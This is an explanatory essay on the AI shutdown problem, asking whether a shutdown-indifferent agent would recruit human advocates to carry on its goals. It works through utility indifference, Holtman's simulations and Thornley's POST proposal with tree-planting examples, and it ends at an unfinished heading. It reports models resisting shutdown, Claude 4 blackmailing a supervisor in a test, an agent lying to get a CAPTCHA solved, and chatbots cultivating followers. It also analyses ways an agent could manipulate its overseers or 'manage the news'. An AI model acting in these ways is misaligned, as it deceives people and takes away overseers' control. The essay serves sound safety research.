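# Would an AI that is indifferent to shutdown recruit people to carry on its goals?

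## The shutdown problem and the human advocate

The shutdown problem is the open problem in AI safety of building an artificial agent that stops when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This wording follows *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024). The problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Most work on the problem concerns the agent's attitude to the button. But an agent that does not interfere with the button could still have goals that depend on what happens after it stops. If people will carry on its project, shutdown sets the project back less, and the agent may have reason to look for such people beforehand.

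### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest one. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, drew on a theorem from economics to argue that powerful AI systems will tend to maximise expected utility, because an agent that doesn't can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. Words like "prefers" and "wants" are shorthand in this literature, and Thornley notes that a sceptic can read them as "acts as if it wants".

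An agent can resist shutdown without any instinct for survival, because it expects to achieve less of its goal once it is off. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Omohundro's example is a robot that cares only about chess. It would play no more games after being switched off, so it rates any action that allows the switch-off very low. Arbital's *Utility indifference* uses the example of an agent that makes paperclips, which resists shutdown because it expects to produce fewer of them once it is off.

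If an agent's goal is that coffee arrives, it can protect that goal by staying on or by leaving behind a person who cares about coffee, since someone else can fetch it. A chess robot that counts only its own wins gains nothing by leaving chess lovers behind, because their wins don't add to its score. Russell's line about coffee and Omohundro's chess robot both illustrate the value of staying on, but the value of leaving someone behind depends on what exactly counts toward the goal.

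In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the basic argument on the grounds that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences. Staying on might serve one of these goals without serving the whole set. The same objection applies to recruitment. An agent that also valued people making up their own minds might not try to recruit them, even if doing so would serve another of its goals.

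The experiments Thorstad reviews had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad takes this as weak evidence that future systems would resist when the stakes were catastrophic, which seems fair. It is even weaker evidence that they would recruit people, because the maths tests included nobody to recruit.

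### A model in three steps

Simple programs pose no shutdown problem, since a programmer can just make them stop. Soares and colleagues locate the trouble in agents capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building new agents that have no button. To study those incentives they reduce the situation to three steps:

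1. The agent takes a first action, a₁, from a fixed menu.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which (o). The event that they press it is called Press.
3. The agent takes a second action, a₂.

The agent plans backwards. For every combination of first action and observation it finds the best second action, A₂(a₁, o). It then picks the first action with the highest expected utility:

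E[U; a₁] = Σ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

The term p(o; a₁) is where manipulation comes in. The chance of a press can depend on what the agent did at step one.

Two scores go into U. The normal utility (U_N) is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and it applies while the agent has received no order to shut down. The shutdown utility (U_S) applies after Press and rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues look for a way of combining the two that meets five desiderata:

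1. After Press, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. It has no reason to prevent Press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents, or successors to itself, only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it maximises the normal utility.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this can violate the second desideratum or the third, depending on the reward for shutting down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects 20 points if it keeps running and the chance of Press is 50%. It can manipulate the programmers to change that chance, but then it expects only 19 points if it keeps running. If shutting down earns 5 points, leaving the programmers alone gives an expected score of 12.5, while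 deceiving them to lower the chance of Press to 30% gives 14.8. If shutting down earns 30 points, the agent does better by alarming the programmers into shutting it down, because raising the chance of Press to 70% lifts its expected score from 25 to 26.7. Neither kind of manipulation raises the expected score if the reward for shutting down is between 16.5 and 21.5, but that range shrinks towards 20 as the points lost by manipulating decrease.

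A fixed reward also goes out of date whenever the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference addresses this by adding what *Human Control* (2023) calls a "carefully tuned compensatory reward", so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

Only the fourth desideratum concerns anyone who might carry on the agent's work. It covers agents that the first agent constructs, which may or may not include people it persuades.

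### Contractors, subagents and advocates

An agent can get help from several kinds of helper, and they behave differently once the agent is gone.

A contractor does a set task for the agent and stops when the task or the pay ends. The startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they finished. The painters did not have to care whether the shop did well.

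Online markets now offer this kind of work in bulk. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 job listings, all but one from RentAHuman, a site that advertised itself as a place where AI agents could hire people. Physical tasks, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75.0% of the listings from accounts that the platform labelled as agents or bots, compared with 55.3% of those from accounts labelled human. The sample was not random, and the audit examined the listings' requirements but not what workers did. Still, a requester who demands proof is buying a task and does not need the worker's loyalty. The requester can also lie to the worker. Thornley mentions an AI agent that falsely told a person it had a visual impairment when it wanted help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out.

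A subagent is an artificial agent that another agent builds or launches to pursue that agent's goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI on a construction project that writes the software for all the heavy machinery. Unless that software also responds to the shutdown button, the diggers keep digging after the AI has stopped. Andon Labs' shops and cafés already divide work in a similar way. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a lead agent with subagents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

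An advocate is a person who has adopted the agent's goal because of the agent's influence and would pursue it without further instruction or pay. The nearest real case is a loose online movement around chatbot characters. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* draws on a search through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and describes people posting on behalf of AIs that claim to be sentient and promote a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* attributes much of their motivation to an inflated sense of importance that the AI planted and reinforced. These are one observer's readings of public posts, but they are decent evidence that chatbots can move people to act for them. They do not establish that the characters had stable goals, or that the people would continue if the chatbot disappeared, as an advocate in the full sense would.

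An agent could want people on its side for three reasons. The first is to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thorstad recounts a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair, and threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. This kind of blackmail doesn't create an advocate, since the supervisor would have given in without caring about anything Claude cared about. But friendly persuasion could serve the same end, and the second and third desiderata are meant to remove the incentive for both.

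An agent might also recruit people for the help they give while it runs. A believer may work for nothing, or find better sites for trees than a hired hand would. The agent could have this reason to recruit even if it were certain that nobody would ever shut it down. If somebody did, the believers would carry on anyway. They would then be by-product advocates, people the agent recruited for their help while it ran who happen to outlast it. Rules about the shutdown button do not obviously cover this kind of persuasion. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) sets out six desiderata for the agent it proposes, and points to a case in which an agent that provably meets all six may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

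The last is the insurance motive, in which the agent wins advocates because they would pursue its goal after it is shut down. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closest to stating it. It argues that an AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible should want other agents to care about titanium cubes, because such agents make more cubes likely. The supplement uses this argument to explain why the AI would protect its own goals from change, but the same reasoning applies to a person who has come to love titanium cubes.

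### A tree-planting agent

In practice, one campaign could serve all three purposes, and an observer might not be able to tell which of them mattered. A small example can separate the purposes. It is not taken from any of the works above, and its numbers are arbitrary.

In this example, an agent aims to plant as many hectares of trees as it can. In the first step, it can either Hire, paying workers to plant, or Convert, spending some of its time persuading people that planting trees is worth devoting their lives to. The programmers then decide whether to press the shutdown button. If the agent shuts down, hired workers stop planting because their pay stops, but converts continue. In version A, the converts add nothing while the agent runs, perhaps because it already uses every sapling it can get. In version B, they also increase planting while the agent runs.

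| Choice | Hectares before the button | Added if the agent runs on | Added if it shuts down | Total if it runs on | Total if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Convert, version A | 9 | 10 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| Convert, version B | 9 | 12 | 6 | 21 | 15 |

Take an ordinary maximiser, with no shutdown utility at all. It counts every hectare, whoever plants it and whenever, and to this agent shutdown is a risk like drought. The button always works, and neither choice changes the chance p of a press, so there is no button to influence. In version A the expected scores are:

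Hire: 10 + 10(1 − p) = 20 − 10p

Convert: 9 + 10(1 − p) + 6p = 19 − 4p

At a 50% chance of shutdown, Hire scores 15 and Convert scores 17. Convert scores higher whenever the chance exceeds one in six. It works like insurance, because the agent gives up one hectare for certain and gets six back if it shuts down. This benefit depends on the converts staying committed. If half of them lost interest and the rest planted 3 hectares, Convert would score higher only when the chance of shutdown exceeded one in three.

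With no risk of shutdown, the agent in version A would hire, since hiring yields 20 and converting yields 19. Its only reason to convert anyone is insurance against shutdown. In version B, converting is better at every value of p, even zero, where it yields 21 and hiring yields 20. The converts are worth having for what they do while the agent runs, and the 6 hectares they plant after a shutdown are a by-product.

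All this assumes that the agent counts trees planted after it is shut down. If its goal covered only the hectares planted before shutdown, Hire would still score 20 − 10p in version A, but Convert would drop to 19 − 10p, so the agent would choose Hire no matter how likely shutdown was.

Having converts also reduces how much the agent loses if the button is pressed. It would lose 10 hectares after Hire, but only 4 after Convert in version A. If it could later cut the risk of a press from 50% to 30%, it would give up as much as 2 hectares to do so after Hire, but no more than 0.8 after Convert. An agent with followers has less reason to resist its own shutdown, so a lack of resistance would be poor evidence that it had made no plans for afterwards.

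## What utility indifference does to the value of an advocate

An agent that only counts hectares of trees will sometimes spend resources on converts who would keep planting if it were shut down. Under the version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analyse, the 6 hectares that converts would plant after a shutdown drop out of the agent's calculation, so it no longer has a reason to recruit people as insurance against shutdown. It also has no reason to care whether the people it recruits for other purposes stop working when it is shut down.

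### From a detonator to a correction term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an imagined AI whose makers do not fully understand its motives. A person holds a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person, and then defect. Armstrong wanted to remove its reason for taking control. If the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

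To set those two values equal by hand, the makers would have to know what defection was worth to the AI, and they don't. Armstrong's method does without that knowledge. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always sets off the explosives. Group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, call the worlds where X happens E₁ and the rest E₀, and write U(E) for the average utility of a set of worlds, weighted by probability. Every world ω in E₁ then gets a new utility:

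v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Worlds in E₀ keep their old utility, u. The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is just U(E₀), so the AI expects the same score however the measurement turns out. Nobody needs to understand what u rewards to make this adjustment. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to, say, a coin toss because the probability of each outcome stays constant and the AI cannot predict the result.

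Later, Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the method from destroying an agent to changing its goal. An agent that maximises u receives a signal to maximise v instead, and the signal passes through a random gate that blocks it only once in a very long while. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus a constant left over from any earlier switches. Here u→v means that the signal got through and u→u means that the gate blocked it. The agent pays back what it expects to score under the new goal and receives what it would have expected under the old one. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, noted that all the indifference methods fit this pattern, in which the agent receives the difference between two expected values.

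Soares and colleagues, a group that included Armstrong, adapted the method to their three-step model. The combined utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

The correction term f depends on the agent's first action, a₁, and its job is to make the two cases equally good in expectation:

E[U_N | no Press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | Press; a₁]

The left side is the normal utility that the agent expects if it takes a₁ and nobody presses the button. For any given a₁ the correction term is a fixed number, so it comes out of the expectation on the right, and the equation gives

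f(a₁) = E[U_N | no Press; a₁] − E[U_S | Press; a₁]

The correction adds a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have gained if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent Press. It also subtracts a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes any reason to cause Press.

Although f depends on what the agent will do after Press, this definition is not circular, because the agent's choice after Press does not depend on f. Adding f changes the value of every second action by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. After Press, the agent therefore picks the action that is best by U_S, and if U_S rewards shutting down, it shuts down (Soares and colleagues, Theorem 3).

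### Why the agent plans as if nobody will press the button

The correction term has a larger effect on the agent's first action. Write p for the chance of Press after a₁. The agent's expected score is

E[U; a₁] = p · E[U_S + f(a₁) | Press; a₁] + (1 − p) · E[U_N | no Press; a₁]

Now put in the formula for f. In the Press case, the penalty cancels the expected shutdown utility and only the bonus remains, which is E[U_N | no Press; a₁]. The other case already has that value. The agent is averaging two equal numbers, so the weights don't matter:

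E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no Press; a₁]

Theorem 4 states that, of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with more expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. It won't give up even a little of that utility just to make Press more or less likely. The agent in the earlier example expected 20 points if it kept running, or 19 if it first manipulated its programmers. It now compares only those two numbers, so it leaves the programmers alone.

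Theorem 5 states the same result in terms of behaviour. Before any button press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. The agent doesn't hold that belief. With the correction term, it can be 99% sure that someone will shut it down tomorrow and still plan for the day after. Armstrong had considered giving an AI a false belief about its off switch, but he chose to change its values instead, partly because nobody could predict what a false belief would do to a very intelligent system.

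### Hiring and converting under utility indifference

None of these papers covers how the formula affects the value of a human follower, but we can work it out from the tree-planting example. The agent's normal utility is the number of hectares planted, no matter who plants them. Suppose its shutdown utility is 1 if it shuts down and 0 otherwise.

In version A, where converts add nothing while the agent runs, hiring yields 20 hectares if nobody presses the button. The correction term after Hire is 20 − 1 = 19, so the agent also scores 1 + 19 = 20 if somebody does. Converting yields 19 hectares if nobody presses the button, and its correction term of 18 brings the score after Press to 19 as well. The agent therefore prefers Hire by 20 to 19, however likely Press is. The converts' 6 hectares exist only in worlds where the agent shuts down, and the formula uses the normal utility only from worlds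 where it keeps running, so the agent no longer has the insurance motive for converting people.

In version B, where converts also speed up the planting while the agent runs, the agent chooses Convert because it scores 21 against 20. If the programmers then press the button, the agent shuts down as it should, but the converts go on to plant their 6 hectares, even though the agent gave those hectares no weight when it chose.

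A further option, "Convert with an end date", shows how little the agent will do about this. Suppose it can recruit the same people as in version B on the understanding that they stop planting when it shuts down. Explaining this and getting their agreement takes time, which reduces the area planted by 0.1 hectare. The agent refuses this option because the total if nobody presses the button is 20.9 hectares, compared with 21 without the end date.

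| Choice | Score for an ordinary maximiser, 50% chance of Press | Score under utility indifference, any chance of Press | Hectares planted by converts after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Convert, version A | 17 | 19 | 6 |
| Convert, version B | 18 | 21 | 6 |
| Convert with an end date | 14.9 | 20.9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser also refuses the end date, but for a stronger reason. It would lose 3.1 points by accepting, mostly because it values the trees that the converts would plant without it. The indifferent agent would lose only the 0.1 hectare. Without that loss, the indifferent agent would have no preference, but the ordinary maximiser would still refuse.

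Theorem 6 states the refusal in general terms. If one first action is better by ε according to the normal utility, given no Press, and another is better by δ according to the shutdown utility U_S, given Press, the agent picks the one with the advantage in normal utility, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. Soares and colleagues apply this to their construction project: the agent will not take even a moment to make the diggers respond to the shutdown button, even if U_S includes a severe penalty for diggers that keep going. When an action lowers the agent's expected utility under U_S, the penalty in the correction term shrinks by the same amount, so the agent expects full compensation. If the designers wrote a penalty for leftover converts into U_S, it would fail in the same way.

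Arbital traces the flaw to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility and offers a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The designers subtracted the expected value of shutdown so that the agent would stop looking forward to it, but the subtraction also stops the agent from caring how well the shutdown goes.

Once Press has happened, the agent does care about U_S, so it would call off its converts if a single message could do this and U_S rewarded doing so. The end date matters when no such message would work, and people who have devoted their lives to planting trees may not take orders from a machine that is about to stop. According to *Human Control*, utility indifference delivers a proper shutdown only if the agent can still obey when the instruction comes, however it behaved at first. An agent can break that condition by recruiting people as easily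 as by using diggers.

Small gains can tip the agent the other way too. In a simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an indifferent agent could press its own button or disable it. It did neither if the action reduced one step's production by 1%, but was willing to do either if the action increased it by 1%. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a similar weakness in a simpler kind of indifference, which compensates the agent only once it has reached a state where someone can shut it down. The agent would avoid that state for a trivial benefit, but not if avoiding it meant a trivial loss. Carey also considers an agent that is always exactly indifferent and finds that its choice is then often undefined. If converting and hiring both yielded 20 hectares, the formula would not determine whether the agent left a movement behind.

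Converts might also plead with the programmers to keep the agent running. Suppose their pleading cuts the chance of Press from 50% to 10% in version B. The agent's score is still 21, so it would not give up any of its score to gain this protection or to prevent it.

The agent still has a motive to recruit converts as insurance against stops other than shutdown, such as its owner going bankrupt or its data centre burning down. The correction term compensates the agent only for Press, and these events can happen when nobody presses the button, so they count in E[U_N | no Press]. If r is the chance of such a stop, and converts carry on after it as they would after a shutdown, then in version A Hire scores 20 − 10r and Convert scores 19 − 4r. The agent converts whenever r exceeds one in six, the same threshold that an ordinary maximiser has for the button. Converts recruited as insurance against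 bankruptcy will also carry on after a shutdown.

### Managing the news

An agent with no incentive to change the probability that its shutdown button is pressed may still have an incentive to change the circumstances in which it is pressed. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

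If the agent watches, the coin is fair whether or not anyone presses the button, so E[U_N | no Press] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so given no Press the agent is certain of 10 points. After tails it shuts down and receives a bonus equal to what it expects given no Press, also 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it expects 10 points from building and only 5 from watching.

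The coin still lands tails half the time. The agent has only arranged for every bad result to occur where the formula compensates for it. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from a long-standing criticism of decision rules that favour an action because it would be good news, even when it does nothing to cause the good result. Arbital describes the same fault in a related rule that always gives the no-Press case a weight of 75%. An agent following that rule would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

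People could in principle do the arm's job. Suppose the season after the tree-planting agent's first step is equally likely to be wet or dry. After Hire, the agent adds 10 hectares in a wet season and 2 in a dry one, for an average total of 16. The programmers rarely press the button, and the weather doesn't affect whether they do. Now suppose the agent can give up one hectare to win over campaigners who plant nothing themselves but will get it shut down if the season is dry. If nobody presses the button, the season must have been wet, so the campaign scores 9 + 10 = 19, which the agent prefers to the 16 it would score without the campaign.

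The agent plants fewer trees as a result. It reaches 19 hectares half the time and shuts down at 9 the other half, so the real average falls from 16 to 14. Even unreliable campaigners would raise the agent's score, as long as they persuaded the programmers in more than 40% of dry seasons.

Campaigners like these need not share the agent's goal, but advocates might suit the role well. Someone devoted to planting trees could reasonably demand that the programmers switch off a machine that managed only 2 hectares in a season. If the converts in version A did this, the agent would choose Convert by 19 to 16, even though they add nothing while it runs and it gives no weight to what they plant afterwards. In this case, the correction term gives the agent a new reason to win advocates, even as it removes another.

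Under the formula, the agent could benefit from campaigners who turn against it after bad results and leave it alone after good ones. Such campaigners would be rather hard to find in practice, because followers often do the reverse and defend a project when it is in trouble. The agent also has cruder methods that require no followers. Soares and colleagues point out that if it cannot reach the shutdown button, it may commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people rush to shut it down. And if the programmers tend to press the button when the agent receives what it regards as very good news, the formula gives it an incentive to change that tendency.

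### What Armstrong's versions repair

The coin trick works because the bonus is an average over all the worlds where nobody presses the button, and the arm changes which worlds those are. Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and Armstrong's formulas already contain something close to it, since they compare worlds with the same history up to a random event that the agent cannot influence. If the coin lands tails and the arm sends the shutdown signal, the agent's compensation is what it would have scored if the gate had blocked the signal after that same tails, which is zero. Building the arm therefore yields 5, the same as watching.

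Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, builds the actual history into the correction openly. When an agent switches from reward R to reward R′ after history h, it receives

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

V*(R, h) is the most the agent could still have expected under the old reward, given the actual history h, and V(R′, h) is what it now expects under the new one. For the tree-planting agent, h includes any dry season that has occurred. If the campaigners cause a shutdown after a dry season, the compensation covers only the 2 hectares the agent would still have planted. Recruiting them yields 15 on average, compared with 16 for Hire, so the agent no longer has this reason to win them over.

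It is less clear whether the repair extends to helpers who keep working. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version averts the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour. Armstrong is more cautious in his own 2015 paper. He lists as an unresolved problem that the agent could create subagents that lack the mechanism for changing goals, and says only that a "small tweak" may resolve it. His caution seems right for converts, because his main theorem holds that the agent acts as a pure maximiser of its old goal before the switch. A pure maximiser of hectares prefers 21 to 20.9, so it would still turn down the end date.

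His version also has drawbacks. The agent gains nothing by keeping the shutdown button working, so it may take the button apart if it needs the materials. It will sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a slight gain now. Armstrong proves that if the agent can achieve a certain gain today or a slightly larger one after its goal has changed, it will wait for the larger gain, even though it knows it will no longer want that gain by then. A tree-planting agent that could plant 5 hectares now, or 6 after a switch to another goal, would put the planting off and never do it. Soares and colleagues write that such agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and may take bad gambles as a result.

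The agent also has no reason to keep the correction, because it would expect to neither gain nor lose anything by deleting C from its own program. Armstrong suggests subtracting slightly less than the full value of V(R′, h), which leaves the agent with a small stake in its new goal and so a small reason to keep C.

*Human Control* analyses a different repair, called causal indifference, which it credits to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

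E[U_N | do(no Press)] + E[U_S | do(Press)]

The "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting the button from outside, so its own actions can't affect the setting. An arm or a campaign then achieves nothing, because neither can change which worlds count as unpressed. The shutdown utility also stays in the sum at full weight, with no subtracted term to cancel it, and the paper shows that such an agent avoids building subagents that won't shut down, provided it has some way to obey. This improves on utility indifference, but the agent still has no reason to keep the people at the button properly informed. Whether it would accept an end date for its converts depends on what U_S counts. If U_S rewards only the agent's own shutdown, the agent still refuses, because the 0.1 hectare is then the only difference between the options.

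### Lobbying and unused equipment in Holtman's simulations

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) tests some of this reasoning in computer simulations of an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying. At first it scores 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth action, the people decide that they no longer want petrol cars and update its reward so that each new one subtracts 2 points. Each round of lobbying delays the update by L steps, where L is the agent's lobbying power.

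Without a correction term, the agent lobbied at every tested value of L above zero, and at 2.0 and above it delayed the update for the whole run. With a correction term like Armstrong's, which automatically balances the incentives to delay and hasten the update, it never lobbied at any value. Holtman's earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had shown how hard it is to get the same result with a fixed reward. With L at 0.6, the agent stopped lobbying when each electric car earned exactly 2 points after the update. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later update, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

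In a second simulated world, the people can also attack the factory. If they update the reward and the factory keeps building petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken, and after three steps they attack and disable its petrol-car equipment. The agent can delay this attack by lobbying too. In this world, the agent with the correction term did lobby against the update when L was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when L was 0.3 or below, or 1.0 or above.

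The lobbying comes from the way the agent calculates its compensation. It estimates what it would have earned under the old reward by simulating a future in which people make the update, the factory ignores it, and the people attack. The compensation is therefore less than the agent could earn if the update never happened, so it has a reason to delay the update. Holtman's traces suggest why only middling power has this effect. A weak lobbyist gains too little time for lobbying to be worthwhile. With L at 1.0 or more, the virtual factory can hold off the attack until the end of the run without lobbying at every step, so the compensation is nearly complete. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard holds up better in more powerful agents. But two toy worlds are weak evidence of a general trend, and the clean result from the first did not hold in the second.

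The lobbying in these simulations affects only when people make their decisions, and it leaves behind nobody who would build cars after the agent had stopped. But the virtual future could also matter for advocates. Suppose the tree-planting agent calculates its compensation in Holtman's way. In the virtual future, the programmers press the button, the agent keeps planting, and they wreck its equipment after 3 more hectares. Hired workers then go home, while converts plant another 4 hectares by themselves. After Press, the score is 10 + 3 = 13 for Hire and 9 + 3 + 4 = 16 for Convert in version A. At a 50% chance of Press, the expected score is 17.5 for Convert and 16.5 for Hire. The agent therefore has the insurance motive again, even though the sabotage would never happen, because the real agent shuts down when told to.

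Holtman also found that the indifferent agent invests as if the update will never come. In a further variant of the car factory, the agent can stop production for one time step to build extra equipment that raises petrol-car production from 10 to 16 a step. Each run offers this chance at a single step. Agents without the correction term took it only if the equipment would at least make up for the lost production before the update. The indifferent agent took it even at step six, just before the update, and never used the equipment.

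Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps awarding solar-panel subsidies under the old rules until the new ones take effect, even when its staff know the scheme has failed. He regards the blindness as useful because officials who plan as if the policy were permanent don't spend time fighting the change.

With people, the same blindness can leave behind advocates whom an ordinary agent would not have recruited. Suppose the agent's goal in version B covers only the hectares planted before it shuts down. Recruiting converts now loses it one hectare at the start and adds two later if it keeps running. An ordinary maximiser would recruit them only if the chance of Press were below 50%. At 90%, it hires, because hiring scores 11 and converting 10.2. The indifferent agent compares only the scores it would get if it kept running, 20 for hiring and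 21 for converting, so it converts, although it will probably shut down before the converts make up for the lost hectare.

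## Agents neutral about when they are shut down, and agents that want to be

Utility indifference removes the insurance motive, but it does so by making the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a design without this fault. His agent allows for early shutdown in its plans but doesn't prefer one shutdown time to another. However, an agent that plans for early shutdown can also prepare for what happens afterwards, so it may again have a reason to win advocates. That depends on whether its goal counts anything that happens after shutdown, which Thornley's formulas leave open.

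### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, described as a sequence of situations and actions, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

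"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. A lack of preference need not be an exact tie. Thornley imagines someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores fits this pattern, because pistachio would have to equal two flavours with different scores. POST requires this kind of lack of preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. Under POST, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer nine to eight if both trajectories lasted two timesteps, but would choose at random between one paperclip in a short trajectory and a million in a long one.

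Thornley argues that a capable agent that is neutral about when it is shut down would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. The agent can't be certain how long it will run, whatever it does. Every action leaves some chance of each length, and resisting shutdown only changes those chances.

He then adds a principle about changing odds. For example, someone with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. Together with POST and some conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, this principle implies Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one trajectory-length to another. More exactly, when two actions leave the same lengths possible, the agent chooses one over the other if it is at least as good at every length and better at some length.

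Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting uses resources that would have made one paperclip, but makes early shutdown much less likely.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
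| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, so it allows the shutdown. Thornley argues that a neutral agent will almost never resist, because nearly every way of resisting takes time, energy or computing power that it could have used for its goal.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says you shouldn't pay because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. That argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case where a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. He replies that the reasoning fails there only because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a broken one. The neutral agent has no such preference for a long life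 over a short one. So the agent is not inconsistent, but it will still pass up good results it could have had by running longer.

### A fixed weight for early shutdown

Neutrality about when shutdown happens doesn't settle a choice between two actions when one is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next timestep if it is still running.

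For such cases Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility of each action at each trajectory-length, then adds up the results without multiplying them by the chances of those lengths. It chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where X_l is what X leads to given shutdown at length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. Earning now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

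Designers can train the agent to give different trajectory lengths different weights, for example by treating a dollar in short trajectories as worth half a dollar in long ones. The agent then behaves like an expected utility maximiser that believes early shutdown has a fixed chance and is certain it can't change that chance. As with utility indifference, the agent doesn't actually hold this belief. It can know that an action would get it shut down and ignore this when it chooses.

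Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which give early shutdown no weight. But giving it no weight removed a reason to recruit advocates, because the 6 hectares that converts would plant after a shutdown didn't count.

### Does the goal count trees planted after shutdown?

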